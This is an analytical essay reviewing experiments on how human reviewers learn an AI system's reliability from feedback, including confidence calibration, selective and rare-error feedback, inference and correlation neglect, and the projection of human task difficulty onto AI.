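Feedback can teach people how a system's confidence relates to its accuracy, not just whether to trust it. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether 200 people could learn this relationship for an AI. In each of fifty trials, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour the AI thought was most numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether it was right. They immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours were equally numerous, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its correctness.

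The AI was right half the time for everyone, but the researchers varied how its confidence related to its accuracy. For some participants, answers with a confidence above 50% were mostly right and the others mostly wrong. An overconfident version was mostly right only when its confidence was above 75%, and an underconfident version was mostly right when its confidence was above 25%. In a reversed version, the AI was usually right when its confidence was low and wrong when it was high.

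People learned all the mappings except the reversed one within fifty trials. The share of correct judgements rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten with the standard AI, from 55% to 87% with the overconfident one, and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one. With the reversed AI it rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of participants in that group still judged no more than 60% of the last twenty trials correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

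Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence c into their own estimate v that it is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how much attention they pay to its stated confidence. After each trial, the person compares v with the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong). Both b and w change in proportion to the difference, and w also changes more when the stated confidence was far from 50%.

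The researchers estimate that people started with b at about 0.6 and w at about 0.7, so when the AI's confidence was 90%, they thought it had an 89% chance of being right. If the AI then turns out to be wrong, that one error lowers b to 0.19 and w to 0.59, given the average learning rates of the group that had the overconfident AI. The next time the AI's confidence is 90%, the person will put its chance of being right at 82%. A few such errors are enough to change how a person interprets the AI's confidence score.

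To learn the reversed mapping, people had to bring w below zero. Those who succeeded brought it to about −2.2. The others ended up at almost exactly zero, which means they had stopped taking high confidence as a sign that an answer was right but had not learned that it was a sign the answer was wrong.

These results are more encouraging than those of the experiment that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed, in which people saw whether the AI was right but usually didn't change their rating of it. People may learn little beyond what their next decision requires. Li and Steyvers' participants had to use the pattern in every paid judgement, while a rating is a separate report that people can easily leave unchanged.

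The conditions were also unusually good for learning. The AI made about 25 errors in fifty trials, participants heard about every one immediately, and the confidence score separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer would have been correct 97% of the time. A clerk whose system gets 1% of figures wrong would have to check about 2,500 figures to see that many errors. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

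### When the reviewer's decision determines the feedback

Many reviewers get feedback on only some of their decisions, and which ones depends on what they decide. Suppose an AI system recommends 1,000 loan applicants to a bank. A loan officer accepts 800 of the recommendations and rejects 200. A recommendation is correct if the applicant would repay the loan.

| | Would repay | Would default | Does she find out? |
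|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations she accepts | 760 | 40 | Yes |
| Recommendations she rejects | 140 | 60 | No |

The system is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants, so its reliability is 90%. The loan officer sees that 95% of the applicants she accepted repaid. If she takes this as the system's reliability, she overrates it. If she also counts every recommendation she rejected as an error, she estimates it at 76%. Even a perfect reasoner could conclude from her records only that the reliability is between 76% and 96%, because the 200 missing outcomes could all be defaults or all be repayments.

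She is likely to be pleased with herself as well, since 95% of her loans were good. But 90% would have been good if she had accepted everyone, and 70% of her rejections were mistakes she will never hear about. In *Confidence in Judgment* (1978), Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth showed that people can have a high success rate among the cases they accept mainly because most cases are good, and can grow confident in a judgement that adds little. They also pointed out that acting on a judgement can change the outcome. If the officer charges doubtful applicants a higher interest rate, more of them will default, and her doubts will look justified.

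Feedback only on accepted recommendations corrects too much trust more easily than too little. A loan officer who accepts bad recommendations sees the defaults. But if two defaults by self-employed applicants persuade her to reject all such applicants, she will never discover that the system is good at assessing them. Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning found a similar asymmetry in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). Participants watched short videos of strangers, decided whether to trust each one with money, and underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Those who learned how every stranger behaved became less cynical than those who learned this only about the strangers they had trusted.

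The clerk's feedback is selective in the opposite way. She checks the figures she doubts but seldom hears about the wrong ones she accepted, so her unwarranted trust can last for years. The mistake a reviewer is likely to keep making depends on whether she learns outcomes mainly for the outputs she accepts or for the ones she doubts.

### Why rare failures count for too little

Even complete and immediate feedback can mislead reviewers when errors are rare, because a short record often contains none. If a system errs on 1% of its outputs and many reviewers each find out which of fifty outputs were wrong, the average of their estimates will be right. But most of them will have seen no errors and might say that the system never fails.

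Psychologists have studied how people learn odds from feedback by having them choose between gambles. *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice* (Ralph Hertwig and Ido Erev, 2009) reviews experiments in which some people read the odds of each outcome and others learned them by trying the options repeatedly. People who read the odds tended to choose as though rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while people who learned from experience tended to choose as though rare outcomes were less likely than they were. One reason people underweight rare outcomes when learning from experience is that they see only a small sample. They also seem to rely on a few recent or remembered experiences even after they have had many.

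Suppose the clerk's system gets 2% of figures wrong, tracing a figure takes $1 of her time, and each wrong figure in the database costs the firm $100. She should trace every figure, since skipping one costs $2 on average. But 98 times out of 100, she will learn from feedback that the figure was right and that tracing it would have wasted a dollar. If she judges by the last twenty figures, she will see no errors about two-thirds of the time and decide that she can safely stop checking. More experience won't correct this, because she never uses more than the last twenty figures.

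The same habit can make her too suspicious right after an error. One wrong figure among the last twenty suggests an error rate of 5%, more than twice the real one. A reviewer can overreact to each failure and still check too little over a whole year. This may help explain why people neglect rare failures but may also abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, a finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) that Walter also discusses.

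Short experiments can hardly detect whether feedback teaches reviewers how reliable a system is. The typical study that Berger and colleagues re-analysed had about thirty trials. If an AI errs on 1% of outputs, roughly three-quarters of the people who see thirty outputs never see an error.

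## Do reviewers miss conclusions they could draw, and does spelling them out help?

A reviewer can have enough evidence to judge a system and still not draw the conclusion. The clerk who corrected four wrong figures in a week and thought no more about them could have concluded that the system is less reliable on reports that print the current year on the right. All four errors came from such reports, even though few reports use that layout.

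Missed conclusions can't explain many of the bad judgements of AI systems in the experiments so far. Many participants never noticed the errors, and others saw observations that were about equally probable with a good system and a bad one, so neither group had the evidence to infer how reliable the system was.

### A test for inference neglect

To show inference neglect, an experimenter has to establish that the clerk saw the errors, that the errors were evidence of how reliable the system is, that she could have worked out what they implied, and that she didn't change her belief about the system as she should have.

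The experimenter can find out what the reviewer saw by asking her at the end of the week which figures she corrected and what those reports looked like. A likelihood ratio gives the diagnostic value of the evidence. To test whether she could have used the evidence, the experimenter can present the same four errors as coming from someone else's system and ask what is wrong with it. If she spots the pattern there, she had the knowledge to spot it in her own work. The experimenter also needs to measure her belief before and after the errors, because a single rating at the end can't show how much it changed.

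People disagree about how far a belief should move because they start with different beliefs. In the experiment that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed, participants therefore said before each task what they would believe about the AI after seeing it get one answer right, and after seeing it get one wrong. If someone says that an error would lower her estimate of the AI from 80% to 65%, but leaves it at 80% after seeing an error, she has neglected the error by her own standard.

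*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compared 3,430 changes in people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy with the changes Bayes' rule required. People's beliefs moved in the right direction, but on average only 52% as far as they should have. That average could come from someone who updates half as much as they should after every observation, or from someone who ignores half the observations and responds fully to the rest. The second is probably closer for many people, since most ratings in Biswas and colleagues' data did not change at all.

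We found no experiment on AI review that reports inference neglect by name or checks all four parts of the test. There is therefore little direct evidence, and the best of it comes from experiments with doctors.

### Physicians who saw evidence against an AI's labels

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. Each physician saw sixty fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

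At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both, because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points. Their average rating was 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others. They had given the drug to 89% of the first group and 56% of the second.

The evidence that contradicted the AI was weaker than it sounds in the study by Vinas and colleagues, who conclude that physicians struggled to learn from it. A typical physician treated about 27 patients labelled highly sensitive, of whom 19 recovered, and 17 with the low label, of whom 12 recovered. Suppose she took the labels to mean that the drug would cure 80% of the first group and 50% of the second. Her record is about nine times as probable at the true cure rate, which was 70% for both groups. If she began with odds of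 nine to one in favour of the labels, she should have ended up undecided, and she would still have expected a cure rate about 15 points higher for the highly sensitive patients. The physicians' actual ratings for the two groups differed by 18.5 points. If she had expected a smaller difference, say 80% and 60%, her record would have been only three times as probable at the true rate.

The results of the first experiment are therefore consistent with physicians ignoring the outcomes, and roughly consistent with physicians trusting the AI at the start and then reasoning well. The researchers asked for ratings only at the end, so we can't tell how much the physicians' views of the AI had changed.

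The mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse. There, 118 physicians judged a drug that had no effect, with 70% of patients recovering whether or not they received it. The correct rating was zero, but the physicians gave 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive to the drug and 47.2 for the others. A typical physician withheld the drug from 19 of those other patients and saw about 13 recover. If the drug had added 47 points to their chances, and 70% recovered with it, only 23% should have recovered without it, and 13 recoveries out of 19 would happen less than once in ten thousand times. The physicians had seen these outcomes, and comparing recovery in treated and untreated patients is an ordinary skill for a doctor.

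They most clearly neglected evidence about the drug. In both experiments, they rated the drug close to 70 for the highly sensitive patients. Since 70 was also the percentage of treated patients who recovered, many of them may have looked only at the patients they had treated. But then they should have given a rating of about 70 for both groups. The AI's label, or the smaller number of patients they treated because of it, seems to have lowered their rating for the other group by about twenty points.

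Neither experiment included physicians who saw no labels or who saw labels from a human expert, so the results don't show that people defer to AI in particular. The same research group had earlier found the same pattern among internet volunteers, without presenting the labels as AI-generated. Vinas and colleagues also accept that the physicians may have deferred for good reason. The disease was invented, nobody had said whether the AI was validated, and doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have strong grounds not to. That makes it reasonable to trust the labels, but gives little support for believing that the drug worked.

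Physicians may also be slow to conclude that a system has got worse. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes a randomised study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers reduced the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked.

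The physicians' own answers gave them some evidence of the AI's decline. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so a physician disagreed with it every time she was right. Physicians got 58% of those cases right, so they agreed with the AI on at most 42%. When the AI was right 90% of the time and physicians 81%, they must have agreed on at least 71% of cases. Agreement therefore fell by at least 29 points, but most physicians still reported no decline.

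Some participants may have noticed the change and blamed the recordings, because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in the last block. Neely also mentions that 38% of the participants were still in training and that most real systems fail less abruptly. But a gradual decline would be harder to notice. Some physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, which ought to make disagreements more obvious, but this did not help them. They were right 52% of the time in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

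### What people fail to take from their own experience

Economists have studied missed conclusions for longer, in settings without AI. In *Learning Through Noticing* (2014), Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein studied seaweed farmers, who start each crop from small pieces of plant called pods. Many of the farmers had years of experience and had seen the result of every harvest, but they paid no attention to pod size, which affects the harvest. Trials suggested that their pods were far from the best size.

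The paper explains this with a model in which people can attend to only some features of what they do, and choose the ones they expect to matter. A farmer who thinks pod size is irrelevant doesn't keep track of it. She then doesn't know which harvests came from large pods, so she can't learn from them that size matters, however many harvests she has.

Hanna and colleagues then gave farmers the data from the trials, but the farmers changed how they farmed only after the researchers showed them a summary that pointed out the relationship between pod size and yield. The sample was 232 farmers in Bali, according to *The Impact of Information Provision on Farmer Decision Making in Indonesia*, a page by J-PAL, a network of economists who run field experiments.

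The clerk may be in the same position as the farmers. She remembers that four figures were wrong but not where the current year was on the page, because it never occurred to her that its position mattered. Strictly speaking, she failed to notice. The farmers who had the trial data but learned nothing from it until a summary changed their minds are closer to inference neglect, because the summary only rearranged observations they already had.

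People can also go wrong by failing to account for what they haven't seen. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke in which one person and five computer players each received a number, and the person had to estimate something that depended on the average of all six. Enke sorted the players into a high-number group and a low-number group, and the person saw only the numbers in her own group.

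Suppose the six numbers are 90, 80, 70, 40, 30 and 20, and hers is 80. She sees 90, 80 and 70, which average 80, although the average of all six is 55. She knows that three players are missing and that their numbers are low, so she could allow for them, but many of Enke's participants didn't. Most participants either ignored the missing numbers completely or allowed for them fully, so an average error would describe hardly any of them.

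The clerk faces the same problem as Enke's participants if her firm sends her only the figures with a confidence score below 95. She may know about this rule and still assume that the system's overall error rate is the same as the error rate in her queue. If reviewers are like Enke's participants, only some of the clerk's colleagues would need a reminder about the figures they don't see.

People can hold on to a wrong idea of how evidence works despite a great deal of feedback. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) studied base-rate neglect, which means judging a case by a test result while ignoring how common the condition is. Suppose that 15% of projects succeed, and that a test predicts success or failure correctly 80% of the time. Of 100 projects, the test will correctly predict success for 12 and wrongly predict it for 17. A project that the test predicts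 will succeed therefore has a 41% chance of success, but many people say 80%.

People kept making the mistake over many rounds of feedback, even though they could see that fewer than half of the projects that passed succeeded. Participants who knew the rates in advance learned less than those who saw only the outcomes. Knowing the rates apparently made them confident in a wrong calculation, so they paid less attention to results that contradicted it. If reviewers behave the same way, telling them how accurate a system is could discourage them from finding out for themselves.

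### Other reasons a reviewer may seem not to have learned

A clerk who keeps overruling a good system may have learned how good it is and still think she is better. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues traced people's weak response to the AI mainly to this kind of overconfidence. One of the researchers told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that they compared how people combined their own information with the AI's to how an ideal reasoner would. They divided the difference into two biases, treating one's own information as more accurate than it is and treating the AI as less accurate than it is.

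Suppose a reviewer's own evidence favours "true" by four to one, and the AI's answer favours "false" by nine to one. She should conclude that the claim is false, with odds of 2.25 to one. An overconfident reviewer who treats her own evidence as sixteen to one will decide that it is true. So will a reviewer who weighs her own evidence correctly but treats the AI's answer as only three to one.

Their decisions are identical, but an experimenter can tell the two reviewers apart by asking each for a probability before showing her the AI's answer. The overconfident reviewer will say 94%, and the modest one will give the correct figure, 80%. Only the modest reviewer has a wrong view of the AI. Lessons about the system's reliability won't help the overconfident reviewer, who may already know it precisely.

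A reviewer may also count the same evidence twice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own reading, an error economists call correlation neglect. The two readings are not independent because the radiologist and the AI look at the same scan. If a harmless shadow looks like pneumonia to both, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. On average, the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance, while background information about the patients did.

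Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, tested whether people stop counting the same information twice when they are told that two sources overlap. They asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to diagnose possible urinary tract infections in patients described in short vignettes. The physicians saw the result of a cheap urine test called a dipstick, the prediction of an equally accurate hypothetical AI tool, or both. In some cases, the researchers told them that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account. The dipstick result then added no information, but physicians responded to it almost as much as when it was new.

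For example, suppose a physician thinks an infection is 50% likely, and the AI's positive prediction should raise her estimate to 66%. If she also counts a positive dipstick that the AI has already used as equally strong evidence, her estimate will rise to 79%. In the experiment, physicians were more likely to prescribe antibiotics when they saw both positive results than when they saw an equally informative AI prediction alone.

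A reviewer can appear well calibrated because correlation neglect, which makes people conclude too much, offsets inference neglect, which makes them conclude too little. The clerk might fail to count the errors she corrects against the system, yet trust it more when its figures match hers, even though both copied them from the wrong column. To separate the two habits, an experimenter has to vary how much information the reviewer and the system share, as Huang and colleagues did.

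Perhaps people could draw the conclusion but don't think it is worth the effort. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) offers some evidence on how payment affects this. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with AI advice available almost stopped saying "I don't know". They were right about a third as often as participants without it and nearly twice as confident.

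When the researchers paid for correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people asked for the advice less, followed it less and were right more often. They still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Lack of effort therefore explains part of the result but may not explain the rest, although larger payments might have had a larger effect. The experiments measured whether people admitted they did not know an answer, which is quite different from learning how reliable the system is.

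Saving effort is sensible, not neglectful, when the conclusion is worth little, but for the clerk it could be worth a lot. If all the errors are in the tenth of reports with the unusual layout, knowing this would let her trace about 100 figures a week instead of 1,000, which would take just over three hours instead of 33. Even if she spent a whole day studying her corrections, she would recover the time within a week. But she can't know that before she looks, so never opening the log may be a reasonable decision that turns out badly.

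### What to tell a reviewer

If reviewers miss conclusions, the firm can try to supply them. It could put any of these messages on the clerk's screen.

| Message | What it gives her | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes. Check important figures." | Errors are possible | How common they are and where to look |
| "98% of this system's figures are correct." | Its average reliability | Whether that holds for the report in front of her, and what her own corrections add |
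| "49 of 50 revenue figures, from randomly chosen large companies, were correct in March." | The same average, how firm it is and where it applies | What her own corrections add |
| "Your last four corrections all involved reports with the current year on the right. Only one report in ten looks like that. Expect more errors there." | What her own corrections imply | Which of her next reports have that layout |

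A general warning gives people almost no evidence about a particular system, because firms print the same words beside reliable and unreliable ones. It might make people more careful, but the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study and the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers had all read some kind of warning and were still poor at spotting errors. Neither experiment had a group without a warning, so the warnings may have helped a little.

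Telling reviewers the AI's accuracy is more informative, and it can change their behaviour. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on each application when they knew they had the more accurate AI. But in the experiment with 160 faces, Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants in the instructions that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and that half used its advice much like the others did. At the end, their estimates of its accuracy were off by 13.8 points on average, compared with 18.4 for the others, which is a small improvement given that they had been told the figure.

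Kovach and colleagues also gave these participants more detailed figures beside every recommendation. The AI correctly classified about 83% of people over 21 and about 70% of people under 21. Its "under 21" recommendations were more likely to be correct than its "over 21" ones, though it would be natural to conclude the opposite from these figures. Of the 80 people over 21, the AI classified 66 correctly and 14 as under 21. Of the 80 people under 21, it classified 56 correctly and 24 as over 21. So "over 21" was correct 66 times out of 90, or 73%, and "under 21" was correct 56 times out of 70, or 80%.

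Participants who had these figures estimated that the AI's "over 21" verdicts were right 70.9% of the time and its "under 21" verdicts 62.2%, when the "under 21" verdicts were in fact more reliable. People without the figures made the same mistake (65.1% and 58.3%), so the figures weren't its only cause, but seeing them didn't correct it either. To turn the AI's hit rates into the reliability of its verdicts, participants needed to know what share of the faces belonged to people over 21, and nobody told them that it was half. Someone good at algebra could have worked out the share roughly, though few people would attempt that while judging faces. Hit rates of 83% and 70% give an overall accuracy of 76% only if about 46% of the people are over 21, in which case "over 21" would be right about 70% of the time and "under 21" about 83%.

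The physicians in Huang and colleagues' study had a similar problem with the AI tool. The researchers told them its accuracy, which was the same as the dipstick's. They still changed their diagnosis 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third of them largely ignored the AI. Those who used it treated positive and negative predictions as equally strong evidence, although the negative ones were stronger.

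The paper's accuracy figures for the standard dipstick test show why. The test detects 81% of infections and correctly gives a negative result for 58% of uninfected patients. A positive result is 1.9 times as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one, while a negative result is three times as likely in an uninfected patient. Someone who initially puts the chance of infection at 50% should raise it to 66% after a positive result and lower it to 25% after a negative one. If she treats the negative result as no stronger than the positive, she will lower it only to 34%. In the experiment, physicians prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI prediction than after a negative dipstick.

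The physicians made no such mistake with the dipstick, so they could handle the arithmetic in practice. Huang and colleagues suggest that the physicians had learned in training how to read a dipstick but had no such rule for the AI. The percentages were the same, but the physicians lacked the habit of turning the AI's percentages into a diagnosis. The patients and the AI tool were hypothetical, and physicians might acquire that habit after a few months with a real tool.

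People may use evidence incorrectly even when they know exactly how strong it is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) found that participants who saw a signal's strength as a number still concluded too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones, as if the strength were closer to some moderate level. The same pattern appeared in betting and financial markets.

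A reviewer with this habit could badly misjudge a system, because correct outputs are weak evidence and errors are strong evidence. With the two extraction systems that err on 2% and 10% of figures, a correct figure favours the better system by 1.09 to one, and an error favours the worse one by five to one. If the clerk traces eleven figures and finds one error, she should favour the worse system by about two to one. But if she reads each correct figure as 1.3 to one and the error as three to one, she will favour the better system by more than four to one.

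It is safer to tell reviewers what conclusion the observations support. The best evidence for this comes from the seaweed farmers, who ignored the data but acted on a summary of which pods grew best. The Danish physicians learned that the AI's prediction already included the dipstick result, but nobody told them what to do about it, and most carried on as before. The two studies differ in many other ways, but it makes sense that people use a conclusion more readily than a premise.

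A stated accuracy is also a conclusion, but somebody else has drawn it from evidence the clerk hasn't seen. If the data team tells her that the system is 98% reliable, she has the right number but doesn't know how much a correct figure or an error should change it. Suppose she then traces twenty figures and finds three errors. If the 98% came from a test of 50 figures with one error, she should combine the two records and raise her estimate of the error rate from 2% to almost 6%. If it came from 5,000 figures with a hundred errors, and the system hasn't changed since, her estimate should hardly move.

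But the system may have changed. If there was a one-in-ten chance that last night's update raised its error rate from 2% to 10%, the clerk should now be 77% sure that it did, because three errors in twenty are 29 times as likely at the higher rate. If all she knows is that the system is 98% reliable, she may put the errors down to bad luck, and seeing that figure on her screen will make that more likely. She would be better off with a note that three errors in twenty are very unusual for this system and that she should report them.

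## Do reviewers carry what they have seen over to the right cases?

A clerk who knows that the system misreads reports with the current year in the right-hand column can tell from the column order when to be careful. Usually she has no such rule, and has to predict how well the system will do on other figures from the ones she has checked.

People constantly make such predictions about one another, and it usually works well to assume that someone who can do a hard task can also do an easier one of the same kind. A colleague who can read a bank's accounts can surely read a bakery's. But AI systems can fail at tasks that people find easy and succeed at tasks that people find hard, a pattern researchers call the "jagged frontier". *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) mentions systems that can summarise vast amounts of text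 but miscount the letters in a common word.

### Judging an AI like a student

Human projection is the habit of assuming that what is hard for people is also hard for an AI. *Human Learning about AI* explains its effects with the kind of model that test designers use to grade students. In this model, a student's chance of solving a problem rises with the student's ability and falls with the problem's difficulty, so a failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the problem is easy, and a success is stronger evidence of high ability when the problem is hard.

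Suppose a good student solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones. A good AI system solves 95% of both kinds, and a weak one solves 80% of both. The table shows how strongly each result favours one hypothesis, good or weak, over the other.

| Result | If a student produced it | If the AI system produced it |
|---|---|---|
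| Fails an easy problem | 20 to 1 in favour of "weak" | 4 to 1 in favour of "weak" |
| Fails a hard problem | 2.3 to 1 in favour of "weak" | 4 to 1 in favour of "weak" |
| Solves an easy problem | 1.2 to 1 in favour of "good" | 1.2 to 1 in favour of "good" |
| Solves a hard problem | 6 to 1 in favour of "good" | 1.2 to 1 in favour of "good" |

A reviewer who judges the AI system as if it were a student will react far too strongly when it fails an easy problem and too weakly when it fails a hard one. They will also be much too impressed when it solves a hard problem.

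To find out whether people think this way, the researchers used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. An August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and failed about as often on easy ones as on hard ones. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do on particular problems, and another 222 to predict how a randomly chosen person would do.

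Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. They expected a random person to solve about 85% and 30%. Difficulty therefore affected predictions about ChatGPT roughly half as much as predictions about people. This may be only because participants thought ChatGPT was better at maths, since difficulty had a similarly small effect on the most optimistic tenth of participants who made predictions about people.

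Participants also saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and then revised their prediction for another. According to the paper's estimates, a success raised their prediction by about 13 percentage points more if the problem was among the hardest than if it was among the easiest. A failure lowered it by about five points more if the problem was easy. Both differences fit the student model, but the evidence is stronger for successes than for failures.

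Participants had some reason to use human difficulty as a guide, since they knew little about ChatGPT and problems that are difficult for people are often difficult for machines too. Their guess misled them because this model's failures happened to be unrelated to difficulty. The model is now old, and the same guess would be right for a system that failed mainly on the hardest problems. The experiment shows what people assume, but a reviewer has to find out whether the assumption holds for each system.

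### Sixty chances to learn otherwise

A wrong first guess does little harm if experience corrects it. In another experiment in *Human Learning about AI*, 117 participants decided sixty times whether a person or an AI should attempt a maths problem, and learned after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants decided who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the grade-school problems to people and the high-school problems to the AI.

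For half of the participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and appeared to type out its answers. In this group, 34% gave Morgan both kinds of problem. The other participants read about a "black box" with no human features, and 15% gave it both kinds. In the Morgan group, 55% divided the problems in the best way, compared with 73% in the black box group.

The paper explains the difference with the student model. Someone who thinks of ability as a single quantity sees Morgan do better than people on high-school problems and concludes that Morgan is more able overall, and so must be better at grade-school problems too. That person then gives Morgan all the work. The paper proves that a person who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI can never settle on dividing the work, even when this is clearly best. The researchers assume that people project less when an AI seems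 less human.

Some participants may have given the AI everything because of bad luck. If someone sent half of the thirty grade-school problems to people and half to the AI, there was about a 30% chance that the AI would do at least as well as people. The mistake also did little harm, losing only about one correct answer in twenty problems. But luck and low stakes affected both groups, so they can't easily explain why participants trusted Morgan with everything more often.

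Participants also expected less from the black box at the start, which could have made them more reluctant to use it, but adjusting for these expectations hardly changed the difference between the groups. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who gave the AI everything but did not increase the share who made the best choice. The researchers think many of these participants misjudged which problems people find hard, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the later sample. The evidence that a less human presentation improves decisions therefore comes from only 117 people.

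### Useless answers that seem stupid

The same researchers ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. Dewey picks the best match for a parent's question from a stock of answers that people have checked, but it sometimes picks an answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat would be useless but understandable, while one about the best brand of baby food would be just as useless and much stranger.

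The researchers found pairs of real conversations in which parents had rated both answers equally useless but thought a reasonable person would be much more likely to make one mistake than the other. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful answers followed by two useless ones. About half the parents saw reasonable mistakes, and the others saw unreasonable ones.

The unreasonable mistakes lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. When parents could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. In the three weeks after the experiment, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey. This last difference is only just significant, because only about six people in the first group and fifteen in the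 second used it.

*Human Learning about AI* argues that the parents misread the unreasonable mistakes. Dewey measures the similarity of texts differently from people, so it can confuse two questions that no person would confuse, and users still found most of its answers very useful. But the parents didn't know how Dewey worked. If bad chatbots confuse car seats with baby food more often than good ones, an unreasonable mistake is a good reason to suspect that a chatbot is bad. We can't tell from one accurate chatbot how often such mistakes come from inaccurate ones. The parents may have made a sensible inference about chatbots in general that was wrong about Dewey.

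### When the location of errors made little difference

Anthis and colleagues tested projection with more observations and with money at stake. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions, ranging from three connected boxes to seven. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then saw a summary of how often it had failed.

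Next, they bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The researchers picked a price at random, and participants who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under these rules, the best bid is exactly what the chance is worth, so someone who expects the tool to succeed 70% of the time should bid 35 cents.

Participants bid 27 cents on average after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Those who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be chance. This does not support human projection, under which failures on easy tasks should lower bids noticeably more. However, participants who had seen failures on simple diagrams had a slightly lower opinion of how useful AI is. In an unplanned analysis, where the errors occurred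 also seemed to matter to people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

Perhaps the diagrams didn't differ enough in difficulty. A person can draw seven boxes almost as reliably as three, whereas people in the maths experiment got about 9% of the easy problems wrong and more than 75% of the hard ones. The small sample of outcomes in the maths experiment may also have mattered. A participant who sees one failure has to rely on assumptions about what it means, but after ten attempts and a summary she can count the failures. The bidding experiment's margin of error also doesn't rule out a modest effect. Failures on simple diagrams might have lowered bids by about three cents, as much as two additional errors did.

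Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care whether they can tell where a tool fails, as well as whether it fails where they expect. People rely on a calculator, for example, because they know what it can do, even though it is nothing like a person. In the experiment, failures on the simplest diagrams formed as clear a pattern as failures on the most complex ones. The researchers did not vary how easy the pattern was to learn, so they did not test this explanation. Average bids also don't show whether participants paid less to use the tool on the kind of diagram it had failed at, a distinction a reviewer would need to make.

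Participants seem to have underreacted to the number of errors. If they had expected the tool to do as well for them as in the demonstration, they should have bid 45 cents after seeing one error and 25 cents after seeing five, a drop of 20 cents. Their bids fell by only six cents. They had to write their own instructions, so they may have expected less success than they had seen. But even if they expected the tool to succeed only 60% as often for them as in the demonstration, their bids should have fallen by 12 cents. They had read the error rate on the screen, so they had not missed the errors.

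### Does the AI have one ability or several?

Human projection concerns easy and hard tasks of the same kind. A reviewer also has to decide how well performance on one kind of task predicts performance on another, such as whether a system that gets revenue figures right will also get lease obligations right. According to *Human Learning about AI*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) found that people generalise from a language model's answers only between some subjects, for example from maths to physics but not from maths to literature. This makes sense if people expect someone who is good at maths to be good at physics too. Vafa and colleagues also found that people often mispredicted what a model could do, especially for larger models.

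People seem to expect an AI's ability to vary less from topic to topic than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 people sixteen sets of twelve trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of an AI or another person. Two-thirds of the participants then learned the actual scores. The study used AI models chosen to be about as accurate on each topic as the people in the comparison.

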